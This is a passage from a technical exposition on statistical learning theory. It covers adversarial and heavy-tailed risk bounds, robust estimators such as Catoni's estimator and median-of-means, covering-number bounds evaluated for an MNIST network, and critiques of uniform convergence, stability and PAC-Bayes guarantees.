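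A construction with 3n inputs shows how it fails. Each input has an infinite set of permitted perturbations, and these sets are disjoint. Each classifier in the class corresponds to a choice of n inputs. It labels one perturbation of each chosen input −1 and everything else, including all the original inputs, +1. No two classifiers label the same perturbation −1, so the VC dimension is at most 1.

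Now choose 2n of the inputs uniformly at random and let P be uniform on them, all with true label +1. The classifier that picks the other n inputs has zero adversarial risk. A learner with n samples sees at most n of the 2n inputs, so at least half of the inputs it has not seen belong to P. The classifier it returns must pick n inputs, and on average at least n/2 of these belong to P. The expected adversarial risk is therefore at least ¼ for every n. Ordinary ERM has zero standard risk here, because every classifier in the class is right on every unperturbed input.

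The function that labels everything +1 has zero adversarial risk, but it is not in the class. Montasser and co-authors' general method also returns a predictor outside the class, a majority vote of several of the class's members. The covering bound correctly gives no guarantee for this example. Any two of the classifiers disagree somewhere, so a cover at a scale below one half needs a separate element for each, and the metric entropy is about 1.9n, which grows in proportion to the sample size.

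## What is guaranteed when losses are heavy-tailed or data are corrupted?

An adversary alters the inputs a model receives after training, but the training data can also cause trouble, because a few losses are enormous or some records are wrong. Suppose the forester now predicts the cost of fire damage in each district instead of the burnt share. Damage in most districts costs little, but a rare fire can cost a thousand times the average, so no useful bound M on the loss exists. Such a loss is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are too common for exponential tail bounds to hold. Theorems describe how heavy the tail is by the largest p for which the p-th moment, the mean of |X|^p for a loss X, is finite.

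### One extreme loss

Hoeffding's inequality relies on the mean of exp(λX), which can be infinite when the loss X is heavy-tailed. McDiarmid's inequality fails too, because replacing one data point can change the empirical risk by any amount. If the losses have variance v, Chebyshev's inequality still shows that the sample mean errs by more than √(v/(nδ)) with probability at most δ. But this bound grows like 1/√δ as δ shrinks, instead of like √log(1/δ).

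Consider a class of two functions. The better one, f*, has a loss of 1,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, so its risk is 0.001 and its variance is 1. The other always has a loss of 0.05. A sample of 10,000 points contains the large loss with probability about 1%. When it does, the empirical risk of f* is at least 0.1, so ERM picks the other function. If the loss of f* were normally distributed with the same variance, an error this large in its empirical risk would be about ten standard deviations and have a probability below 10⁻²⁰.

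A wrong record does the same damage. If a clerk enters a cost of 4,000 instead of 0.4, that record alone adds about 0.4 to the empirical risk over 10,000 districts. Lecué and Lerasle (2017) point out in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* that one bad observation can move a sample mean arbitrarily far, whereas a sample median withstands bad observations until they make up half the data. Bounded losses limit the damage. For example, under the zero-one loss, k wrong records among n change any empirical risk by at most 2k/n.

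### Noise times supremum distance

ERM only compares functions, so it can succeed even when every individual risk estimate is poor. Absolute error has Lipschitz constant 1 in the prediction, so the losses of two predictors h and g at a point (x, y) differ by at most |h(x) − g(x)|, however large y is. Chaining the gap between true and empirical risk in the supremum metric uses only the size of these differences, so the bound of 12 C(F)/√n on the expected excess risk holds without any M, as long as the mean loss is finite. For the forester's straight lines the bound is about 9/√n, whatever the largest fire costs. The clerk's error changes the comparison between any two lines by at most 2/10,000.

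Squared error is harder, because the losses of h and g differ by (g − h)(2y − h − g), which grows with y. If y is the best prediction plus noise ξ, the noise contributes 2ξ(g − h), which is at most 2|ξ| ‖g − h‖. In this bound, |ξ| depends only on the data point, and the class enters only through the supremum distance ‖g − h‖. An L₂ distance does not allow this separation in general, because the noise may be largest where h and g differ.

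Suppose all predictions lie in [−B, B], and let S² be the sample average of (|yᵢ| + B)². On the sample, the root-mean-square difference between the losses of h and g is at most 2S‖h − g‖. A u-cover of the predictors is therefore a 2Su-cover of the losses at the sampled points, and symmetrisation and chaining give

expected excess risk ≤ 48 √(E(|Y| + B)²) · C(H)/√n,

where C(H) is the entropy integral of the predictors. The outcome Y needs only a finite second moment. A supremum cover of the losses themselves would not work, because y is unbounded and the distance between two losses is infinite.

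*Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization* (Balázs, Szepesvári and György, 2016) states this separation as a general condition, that the difference between two losses is at most a factor G(x, y) times a distance between the predictors. Its bounds hold with high probability and allow unbounded predictors, but they require tails at least as light as an exponential distribution's.

### Catoni's estimator in place of the sample mean

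Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2014), in *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses*, replace the sample mean with an estimator that Catoni published in 2012. It uses the function

ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, with ψ(−x) = −ψ(x),

which is close to x for small x and grows only logarithmically for large x. The estimated risk of f is the number μ that solves

ψ(α(f(z₁) − μ)) + … + ψ(α(f(zₙ) − μ)) = 0.

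If ψ were the identity, the solution would be the sample mean. The parameter α sets how large a loss must be before the estimator reduces its influence.

The estimator needs only a finite variance because exp ψ(x) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2 for every x. This makes the mean of exp ψ(X) finite whenever the variance is, so it can replace the exponential moment in Hoeffding's argument. With α close to √(2 log(1/δ)/(nv)), the error is at most about √(2v log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − 2δ, as it would be for normal data. In the example, with δ = 0.005, a sample that contains one large loss gives an estimate of 0.019 for f* instead of 0.1. The wrong function gets the lower estimate only if the sample contains three large losses, which happens about once in six million samples.

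Brownlees and colleagues choose the function f̂ with the smallest Catoni estimate. They assume that every loss in the class has variance at most v, where v is known. For a fixed μ, write A(f) for the sample average of ψ(α(f(z) − μ))/α and Ā(f) for its expected value. The proof has three steps.

1. Choose μ slightly above the risk of f*, so that with high probability the estimate for f* is below μ. The estimate for f̂ is then below μ too. Since A(f̂) falls as μ rises, A(f̂) ≤ 0.
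2. Bound the largest difference between A(f) − Ā(f) and A(f*) − Ā(f*) over the class by generic chaining. The slope of ψ is at most 1, so replacing f by g changes each term by at most |f − g|. Bernstein's inequality then controls the increments by the L₂ distance and the supremum distance together.
3. Conclude that Ā(f̂) is small. Since Ā(f) differs from R(P, f) − μ only by a quadratic term of order α, the risk of f̂ is close to μ.

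For n large enough, this gives with probability at least 1 − 3δ

excess risk ≤ 12 √(2v log(1/δ)/n) + L log(2/δ) (Γ₂/√n + Γ₁/n),

where L is a universal constant. Γ₂ is the generic chaining quantity in L₂ distance. Γ₁ is its counterpart in the supremum metric, and is at most a constant times the integral of log N(F, u), without the square root in Dudley's integral. The rate is 1/√n, but for metric entropy of order u^(−a) the integral for Γ₁ is finite only when a is below 1.

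For squared error, Γ₁ is infinite, so Brownlees and colleagues measure distance at the sampled points and separate the noise from the predictors as above. If Y has a finite fourth moment, their bound has the same rate for a < 2.

Step 2 uses only the fact that ψ has slope at most 1, which is also true of the identity function. With the identity in place of ψ, the same chaining bounds the excess risk of ordinary ERM by the second term alone, including for squared error. So these theorems do not show that Catoni's estimator improves on ERM, although Brownlees and colleagues write that ordinary ERM cannot satisfy a bound like the first one.

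Catoni's estimator has a provable advantage when the class contains few functions but their losses differ greatly. For N functions, the union bound gives an excess risk of at most about 2√(2v log(N/δ)/n), which does not depend on the supremum distance between them (1,000 in the example). A cover at a single scale extends this bound to infinite classes. If two losses differ by at most u everywhere, their Catoni estimates also differ by at most u, so rounding functions to the cover adds 4u to the bound, as usual.

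In simulations, the Catoni version of least squares had a large advantage over ordinary least squares when the noise was heavy-tailed. Brownlees and colleagues used linear regression with five correlated features and Pareto noise, which has finite moments only of order below its tail index β. With 500 observations, the excess risk of ordinary least squares was 3.2 times that of the Catoni version at β = 2.01, 1.5 times at 3.01 and 1.02 times at 6.01. The theorem for squared error requires a finite fourth moment, so it does not cover the cases with the largest gains.

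### Median-of-means and wrong records

The median-of-means estimator, unlike Catoni's, does not require a bound on the variance. It splits the sample into K equal blocks, averages each block and returns the median of the K averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block average errs by more than 2√(vK/n) with probability at most ¼. The median errs by that much only if at least half the blocks do, and by Hoeffding's inequality this has probability at most e^(−K/8). So K = 8 log(1/δ) blocks are enough for a failure probability of δ.

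The table gives the guaranteed error for 10,000 losses with variance 1.

| Failure probability | Sample mean, by Chebyshev | Catoni | Median-of-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.12 |
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.045 | 0.17 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 0.054 | 0.21 |

Median-of-means also tolerates wrong records, since k of them can spoil at most k blocks. With K = 4k blocks, a similar argument bounds the error by √(32vk/n), except with probability e^(−k/8). If v = 1 and 100 of the 10,000 records are wrong, the bound is 0.57. No estimator can avoid an error of order √(vk/n). For example, an event with a probability of almost 1% and a loss of 10 adds about 0.1 to the risk, and someone who can alter 1% of the records can remove it from the data.

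According to *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020), median-of-means can handle data containing up to 50% outliers, but with worse constants. The number of blocks must be more than twice the number of outliers, so if 10% of the data are outliers, each block has fewer than five points.

For learning, Lecué and Lerasle apply the estimator to differences between losses. Their predictor is the h that minimises

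max over g of MOM[(y − h(x))² − (y − g(x))²],

where MOM is the median-of-means. With ordinary averages this would be the same as ERM. With medians it is not, because the median of a difference is not the difference of the medians. Minimising the median-of-means of each loss separately cannot reach fast rates, since each loss contains the full noise, whereas most of the noise cancels in the difference between two similar predictors.

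The minimax squared error on clean Gaussian data, r², is of order d/n for linear regression with d features, n records and unit noise. Lecué and Lerasle prove that wrong records do not change this order until their number k reaches about nr², after which the squared error is of order k/n. Ignoring constants, with 100 features and a million records, about 100 wrong records leave the error at about 0.0001, and 500 raise it to 0.0005. The records may be wrong in the inputs, the outcomes or both, and the other records need only satisfy conditions on first and second moments. However, the theorem allows at most one wrong record in 768, and the constant in front of k/n is at least 266 million.

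The method is practical to compute. At each step, the algorithm finds the block with the median loss difference and takes a gradient step for h and g on that block alone. Reshuffling the blocks at every step improves the results. The algorithm rarely selects blocks that contain outliers, so the selection counts also help to identify the outliers.

In 2014 Brownlees and colleagues said that a remaining challenge was to find entropy bounds for minimising median-of-means over a class. A single-scale cover in the supremum metric easily gives such a bound, because changing a loss by at most u everywhere changes each block average, and hence the median, by at most u. *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (2025) analyses median-of-means over a whole class when only moments up to some order p between 1 and 2 are finite, and applies the results to linear regression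 and to clustering with unbounded inputs.

### When the noise sets the rate of least squares

With light-tailed noise, the squared error of least squares is of order n^(−2/(2+a)) for a below 2. Han and Wellner (2017), in *Convergence rates of least squares regression estimators with heavy-tailed errors*, determine what happens when the noise has only about p finite moments. They assume that the noise is independent of the inputs and that the class is bounded and contains the true function. The squared error is then of order

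n^(−2/(2+a)) + n^(−(1−1/p)).

The entropy determines the rate if p is at least 1 + 2/a, and the noise determines it if p is smaller. The threshold is three moments for the forester's curves with Lipschitz constant 1, where a = 1, and five moments when a = ½. For a richer class, the noise can have heavier tails without slowing the rate, because the entropy already makes the rate slow.

The proof has to bound the largest sum Σ ξᵢ f(xᵢ) over the class, and does so by slicing the noise by size. Only about n · P(|ξ| > t) points have noise above t. If κ(k) is a concave bound on the expected largest sum with random signs over k points, then

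E sup |Σ ξᵢ f(xᵢ)| ≤ 4 ∫ κ(n · P(|ξ| > t)) dt, over t from 0 to ∞.

A class of interval indicators shows that least squares can have the slow rate. Suppose the true function is zero and the class contains it and the indicators of all intervals in [0, 1] of length at least 0.001. With a million points and noise that has about two finite moments, the largest noise value is about 1,000. An interval of length 0.001 around that point contains about 1,000 points. Predicting 1 instead of 0 on the interval lowers the sum of squared errors by about 2,000 at the noisy point and raises it by about 1,000 at the others. Least squares therefore selects an interval indicator instead of the true function, and its squared error is at least 0.001, or n^(−1/2). With Gaussian noise, the error would be of order (log n)/n, or about 0.00001. Han and Wellner construct such classes for every a below 2 and match the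 upper bound up to logarithms.

The squared loss causes this problem. If the prediction rises by 1, the absolute error at the noisy point falls by only 1, and the increase at the other 1,000 points easily outweighs that. Han and Wellner note that minimising absolute error reaches the rate n^(−2/(2+a)) when the noise has only a first moment, provided that its median is zero and its density is smooth enough.

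If the noise depends on the inputs, conditions on the moments of the noise alone cannot guarantee a convergence rate. Even in linear regression with one feature, least squares can then converge arbitrarily slowly.

### Weighted supremum covers

Ding and colleagues replace independence with a bound on the moments of the noise given the input. They also allow infinite variance. Their tool is the weighted supremum distance

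sup w(z) |f(z) − g(z)|, over all points z,

where the positive weight w is small at points where losses can be large. For squared error with predictions in [−B, B], take w(x, y) = 1/(2(|y| + B)). The weighted distance between two losses is then at most the ordinary supremum distance between the predictors. A u-cover of the predictors is therefore a u-cover of the losses in the weighted metric, even though no finite cover exists in the ordinary one.

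Suppose 1/w has a finite m-th moment with m at least 2, and every function has a root-mean-square size of at most σ. Ding and colleagues show that the expected largest gap between sample and population averages is at most a constant times

n^(−1/2) ∫ (1 + √log N₂(u)) du + n^(−(1−1/m)) ∫ (1 + (log N_w(u))^(1−1/m)) du.

N₂ is the covering number in L₂ distance, at scales up to σ, and N_w is the covering number in the weighted metric, at scales up to the largest weighted size of a function. As m grows, the second term approaches the 1/n term of Brownlees and colleagues. For m between 1 and 2, a version of the bound uses L_m distance instead of L₂.

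The formula also shows that a very rich class behaves as if its noise had few moments. If log N_w(u) is of order u^(−a) with a above 1, the second integral is finite only when m is below a/(a − 1). One can always use a smaller m than the data allow, and as m approaches a/(a − 1), the factor n^(−(1−1/m)) approaches n^(−1/a), which is the rate of ERM for a above 2.

For least squares, the bound also depends on an exponent θ between 0 and 1. It measures how well a small root-mean-square difference between two functions limits their largest difference. A smooth function cannot rise steeply at one noisy point and return to zero at once, and for smoothness s in d dimensions θ is 2s/(2s + d). For a general bounded class θ is 0. The squared error due to heavy tails is then of order

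n^(−2/E), with E = (2 − θ)/(1 − 1/m) + θa, up to logarithms.

At θ = 0 this is the rate of Han and Wellner. The table gives the number of moments the noise needs so that this term no longer affects the rate and least squares has the same rate as with Gaussian noise.

| Class | Entropy exponent a | Moments needed if θ = 0 | Moments needed, using smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness 2, one input | 0.5 | 5 | 2.33 |
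| Lipschitz, one input | 1 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Lipschitz, two inputs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lipschitz, ten inputs | 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

For the forester's curves and noise with only 1.5 moments, the rate is n^(−3/7). Ignoring constants, this is 0.0027 at a million samples, compared with 0.01 for the rate without smoothness, n^(−1/3), and 0.0001 for the light-tailed rate.

### Huber and quantile losses for ReLU networks

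The Huber loss equals x²/2 for prediction errors up to a threshold τ and τ|x| − τ²/2 beyond it. Its slope never exceeds τ in absolute value, which limits the influence of any one outcome on the fit. This limit also biases the fit when the noise is asymmetric, by an amount of order τ^(−(m−1)) if the noise has m finite moments.

Ding and colleagues apply this loss to ReLU networks of depth q and width W whose outputs are clipped to a bounded range. Because the weights are unbounded, the proof uses covers at the sampled points. It truncates the functions at a chosen level, applies chaining to the bounded part and bounds the remainder by its mean. The sampling error depends on an effective sample size ñ = n/((qW)² log(qW)). For depth 3 and width 128, ñ is about n/880,000.

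For m ≥ 2 and moderate τ, the root-mean-square error, excluding approximation error, is of order √(τ/ñ) + τ^(−(m−1)) up to logarithms. The first term comes from sampling and the second from clipping. For m < 2, the sampling term is τ/√ñ. The table shows the result of balancing the two terms at ñ = 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

| Moments m | Best threshold τ | Squared error, Huber | Squared error, least squares |
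|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 0.000007 | 0.00003 |

The Huber loss therefore improves the rate only when the variance is finite. In every case, the error depends on the failure probability δ only through √log(1/δ). Earlier work by Fan and co-authors obtained this dependence only for thresholds τ well below ñ^(1/m). Ding and colleagues prove it for every sufficiently large τ, but the coefficient of √log(1/δ) grows with τ, so the guarantee weakens as the Huber loss approaches squared error.

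Quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile of the outcome instead of its mean, requires no finite moments. Its loss has bounded slope, as absolute error does. If the density of the outcome is bounded everywhere and bounded away from zero near the quantile, the squared error is of order 1/ñ plus the approximation error, again with only a logarithmic dependence on δ.

Lecué and Lerasle warn that losses of this kind fail completely in linear regression if even one input has a gross error, because a linear prediction at a huge input can be arbitrarily large. Clipped networks avoid this problem because their predictions differ by a bounded amount at every input. A single wrong record, whether the error is in its input or its outcome, therefore changes the difference between two networks' average losses by at most a constant divided by n.

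## How many samples do the guarantees require for real models?

The covering bounds for networks have explicit constants, so we can evaluate them for a specific network. We use a ReLU network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units, an ordinary choice for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. We give it a single output, as for telling one digit from the rest, and bound its weights, biases and inputs by 1. The loss takes values in [0, 1] and has Lipschitz constant 1 in the prediction.

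### The bound for a network on MNIST

Applying Proposition 14(a) of Deng and colleagues requires three numbers: the exponent S − H (parameters minus hidden units), the constant C₊, and the number G of orderings of the hidden units.

1. The first hidden layer has 784 × 256 weights and 256 biases, the second has 256 × 256 weights and 256 biases, and the output has 257 parameters. The total is S = 267,009. With H = 512, the exponent is 266,497.
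2. C₊ is a base raised to the power S − H. For two hidden layers the base is 12 × 3 × (2B)⁴ × 784 × 256 × 256, which is about 3.0 × 10¹⁰ at B = 1. Its logarithm is 24.1, so log C₊ is about 6.43 million.
3. G is 256! squared, and log G is about 2,300.
4. The expected excess risk is at most 48 (√(log C₊ − log G) + √(S − H))/√n = 48 (2,534 + 516)/√n, or about 146,400/√n.

At 60,000 images the bound on excess risk is 598, although excess risk cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only at about 21 billion images, and below 0.1 at about 2.1 trillion. The same bound applies to adversarial training.

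The reductions from rescaling and reordering lower the threshold by only 0.2%, from 21.49 to 21.44 billion images. This saves 48 million images, which is 800 times the size of MNIST.

### Where the looseness comes from

Much of the excess comes from constants in the proof. The threshold drops to about 250 million images if we chain the gap between risk and empirical risk directly and stop the integral at scale ½, where one constant function covers all the losses. Using a single cover lowers the threshold further, to 4 million images, because Hoeffding's lemma then bounds the expected excess risk by 2u + √(log N(F, u)/(2n)), which for u = 0.01 falls below 1 at that sample size.

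| Argument | Images for a bound of 1 | Images for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 14(a) | 21 billion | 2.1 trillion |
| Entropy integral, chained directly | 250 million | 25 billion |
| Single cover, used directly | 4 million | 430 million |
| Counting 32-bit parameter settings | 3 million | 300 million |

The last row uses no metric. A computer that stores each parameter in 32 bits can represent at most 2^(32S) networks, and the logarithm of that number is 5.9 million. The cover at scale 0.01 needs about 41 bits per parameter, so it is larger than the set of networks the computer can store.

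The weight bound raised to the depth is a smaller cause, because it enters through a logarithm. At B = 1, the factor (2B)⁴ contributes 2.8 of the 24.1 in step 2, and raising B to 10 would add another 9.2. Depth has a larger effect in larger networks. With twenty hidden layers of 256 units, the logarithm of the base rises from 24 to 138.

No choice of constants would bring the single-cover bound below 1 at 60,000 images. Even if each parameter contributed only 1 unit of metric entropy, that would take about 133,000 images. The remaining looseness comes from the theorem's generality. It holds for every distribution on the 784-dimensional cube, whereas handwritten digits occupy a small part of the cube. Liu and colleagues, in their work on robust overfitting, cite an intrinsic dimension of about 13 for MNIST. The theorem also covers every network in the class, including those that training on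 digits never produces.

Trained networks do far better than the bound guarantees. In one of Deng and colleagues' experiments, a network with 1.33 million parameters trained on 10,000 MNIST images classified about 96% of the test images correctly. Networks of the same size trained on 50 images each averaged about 63%, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) made this mismatch widely known. Zhang and co-authors replaced the labels of the training images with random ones and trained standard image networks with unchanged settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, and did so quickly once fitting had started. On CIFAR-10, as the share of corrupted labels rose to 100%, the error on new images approached 90%, the rate for random guessing.

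The experiment shows why no bound for the whole class can explain the good results on real labels. Suppose the networks in a class can assign any of ten labels to each of 50,000 images. We choose the labels at random and draw 25,000 training examples from these images. At least half of the images remain unseen, and any learner gets 90% of those wrong on average. Its expected error is therefore at least 0.45, although some network in the class makes no errors. So at 25,000 examples, every valid bound on excess risk that holds for all distributions must be at least 0.45, even with better covers.

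A natural response is to restrict the class to networks that gradient descent reaches on real data. Many bounds after 2016 did this using norms, such as the distance between the trained weights and their starting values.

### Bounds that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on MNIST. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 one example at a time, until they classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. As the number m of training images grew, the test error fell like m^(−0.43), but the distance from the starting weights grew at least like m^0.4, and the product of the largest stretching factors of the weight matrices grew like m. Two well-known norm-based bounds therefore grew at least as fast as m^0.68. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.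 A bound based on counting parameters, like that of Deng and colleagues, at least always falls with the sample size.

Their theorem shows that the problem can persist even for the smallest relevant class, the classifiers that the algorithm actually returns. In their example, each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than m, say D = 1,000m. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label, 1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise coordinates are independent normal variables with variance 32/D. One gradient step from zero gives the weight vector Σ yᵢxᵢ.

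- On a new point, the signal contributes 4y to the score and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation about 1, so the classifier errs on about one point in 26,000.
- On a training point, the noise coordinates also match their own copy in the weights, which adds about 32 to the correct side.
- If we reverse the signs of all the noise coordinates of the training set, that match counts against the correct label. The score on the correct side is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every point wrong.

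The reversed training set is as likely as the original, because normal noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of all possible samples, but the excluded samples must be the same for every classifier. If δ is at most ¼, a random sample and its reversal both remain with probability at least ½. The bound must therefore hold for a classifier with almost no true error but an error of 1 on one of the remaining samples, so it cannot be much below 1.

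Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units. As the number of training points m grew from 4,000 to 65,000, its test error fell like m^(−1/2). But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified the entire set.

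### Replies, and the position in 2026

Nagarajan and Kolter state limits to the theorem. It concerns two-sided bounds, which also control how far empirical risk can exceed true risk. It does not rule out uniform convergence for gradient descent with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and Nagarajan repeats this caveat in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). The theorem also does not contradict the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learning a class of classifiers. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, the classical theorem concerns learnability in general, while the generalisation puzzle concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

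Two replies from 2020 use these gaps. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro studied uniform convergence only over predictors with zero training error. The reversed sample in the example above then causes no trouble, because the classifier does not fit it. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy compared the learned predictor with a simpler surrogate and applied uniform convergence to the surrogate. In the example, the surrogate could be the classifier without its noise weights, which has few parameters and a small test error. Nagarajan and Kolter accept the bound for that simpler classifier but object that it does not fully explain why the original one works. One must also show that the noise weights rarely change a prediction on new data, which in the example follows from the 4 to 1 ratio of signal to noise.

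By 2026 the debate had moved to benign interpolation, the question of why networks that fit their training data perfectly still predict well. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) treat it as settled that bounds based on the whole model class are vacuous for modern networks, and so fail to explain deep learning. On many newer accounts, training favours simple models among those that fit perfectly, where simple means having a low norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems connect generalisation with the simplicity of a class, and that no theorem does this for the simplicity of an individual model.

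Deng and colleagues suggest tightening the covering bounds by also merging networks that agree on the sampled inputs but differ elsewhere. Such covers could be much smaller for networks with more parameters than data. But they would no longer control how the networks behave between the samples, which robust learning requires.

### A bound that depends on the best loss only

The bound in Zeng and Lam (2021), *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, does not depend on the size of the class because the learner minimises a robust risk. Let f̂ minimise the largest risk over a ball of distributions around the sample. If the ball contains P, then, as for the Wasserstein ball, the true risk of f̂ is at most the robust empirical risk of f*. The excess risk of f̂ over f* is therefore at most the gap between the robust empirical risk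 and the true risk of f* alone. ERM has no such inequality for its minimiser, so its analysis needs a supremum over the class.

Their main case measures distance between distributions by the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference in averages over functions of norm at most 1 in a kernel space. If the kernel is at most 1 and f* has norm Λ in that space, a radius of (1 + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√n is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ,

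excess risk ≤ 2Λ (1 + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√n.

With Λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.028 at 60,000 samples, however many parameters the class has.

Λ depends on f*, which is unknown, so the bound cannot be computed from data. A richer class may also have a different best function with a larger norm. The Gaussian kernel's space contains no nonzero polynomial on a domain with an interior. It also excludes any ReLU network with a corner inside the domain, because functions in the space are infinitely differentiable. For losses outside the space, Zeng and Lam approximate f* by functions inside it, but the bound then shrinks only like a power of log n. The learner must also solve the robust problem exactly over the whole class, which is infeasible for a deep network.

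Other distances have other costs.

- With the order-1 Wasserstein distance, the bound is proportional to the Lipschitz constant of f* alone. But a ball that contains P has a radius of order n^(−1/d), so with 784 pixels halving the bound takes 2⁷⁸⁴ times as much data.
- With the χ²-divergence, P must have finitely many points, since a reweighted sample cannot match a continuous distribution. For ten equally likely points and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires at least 40 trillion samples.

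Zeng and Lam's simulation is close to the best case. The loss is ½‖θ − v‖² + z·(θ − v), where z is uniform on a five-dimensional cube and v is known to the learner. At θ = v the loss is zero for every z, so Λ = 0. With 200 samples and z between −100 and 100 in each coordinate, the robust method had an excess risk below 10⁻²⁰, compared with about 10 for ERM. The experiment also used the best of several radii. The result confirms the mechanism, but few practical problems have a candidate whose loss is constant in z.

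### Stability

Stability bounds analyse the learning algorithm and ignore the functions it never returns. An algorithm is uniformly γ-stable if replacing one training example changes the loss of the learned model by at most γ at every data point. The expected gap between its risk and its empirical risk is then at most γ. Bounds that hold for nearly every sample took longer. The bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff from 2002 contains the term γ√n, and work up to 2020 reduced this to γ log n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, removed the logarithm. For losses in [0, M], the gap is with high probability at most a constant times

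γ log(1/δ) + M √(log(1/δ)/n),

and they prove that no better bound holds for all stable algorithms. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, the stability terms in the three bounds are 1, 0.09 and 0.01, ignoring constants and δ.

The result is strongest for convex problems. If each loss is Lipschitz with constant L and strongly convex with constant λ in the parameters, the excess risk of ERM is of order L² log(1/δ)/(λn), with no explicit dependence on the number of parameters.

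Uniform stability gives no useful guarantee for networks that can fit any labels. If we change the label of one training example, the network trained on the original data predicts the old label at that point, and the network trained on the altered data predicts the new one. The zero-one loss at that point, measured against the old label, goes from 0 to 1, so γ = 1. Stability can also worsen as training continues, so the usable guarantees require early stopping or strong regularisation. Like a covering bound, uniform stability is a worst-case condition, because it must hold for every pair of neighbouring samples.

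### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised predictor, which draws its parameters from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Before seeing the data, one fixes a reference distribution Π over parameters, called the prior. For losses in [0, 1] and with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average risk under Q ≤ average empirical risk under Q + √((KL(Q, Π) + log(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

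If Π is uniform over N functions and Q always picks the same one, the KL divergence is log N, as in the finite-class bound. The divergence is smaller when Q is spread out, because the learner then need not specify its parameters precisely.

With 60,000 images, the penalty is below 1 only if the divergence is below about 120,000. This limit is 0.45 per parameter for the MNIST network, compared with 29 for the cover at scale 0.01. A divergence of 5,000 would give a penalty of 0.20. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed bounds below 1 for randomised networks with many more parameters than training examples.

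However, the guarantee covers the randomised network, not the one that training produced. Extending it to the original network is hard, and Nagarajan and Kolter prove that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples. Their measurements suggest one reason. If Π and Q are normal distributions with variance s² centred on the initial and trained weights, the divergence is the squared distance between those weights divided by 2s². The distance grows like m^0.4, so with s fixed the penalty falls only like m^(−0.1), much more slowly than the test error.

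PAC-Bayes bounds extend to adversarial perturbations because the adversarial risk is an ordinary average, but the learner must compute the worst loss, or an upper bound on it, at each training point.

### Classes for which the covering bounds are informative

The bound for the MNIST network is useless because the class has more parameters than the sample has images. For smaller or smoother classes, 60,000 samples are enough for a useful bound. The table gives the best bound on expected excess risk from a single cover or from direct chaining, with absolute error unless stated otherwise.

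| Class | Parameters | Bound at 60,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines on [0, 1] | 2 | 0.012 |
| Linear classifiers with ten features, hinge loss | 10 | 0.052 |
| Curves with Lipschitz constant 1, starting at height 0 | infinitely many | 0.043 |
| Gaussian-kernel ball, one input, width and radius 1 | infinitely many | 0.079 |
| ReLU network, one input, 32 hidden units | 97 | 0.090 |
| ReLU network, 784 inputs, 2 hidden units | 1,573 | 0.49 |
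| ReLU network, 784 inputs, two layers of 256 units | 267,009 | about 8 |

The bounds are informative for models with up to roughly a hundred parameters, and also for infinite-dimensional classes of smooth functions with one-dimensional input.

The rates can also be useful even when the constants are not. The rates for smooth regression and for parametric classes under reweighting match lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, so they correctly describe how the number of samples needed depends on dimension, smoothness and the order of the ball. They apply to the worst-case distribution, so they don't determine how trained networks rank on a particular data set.
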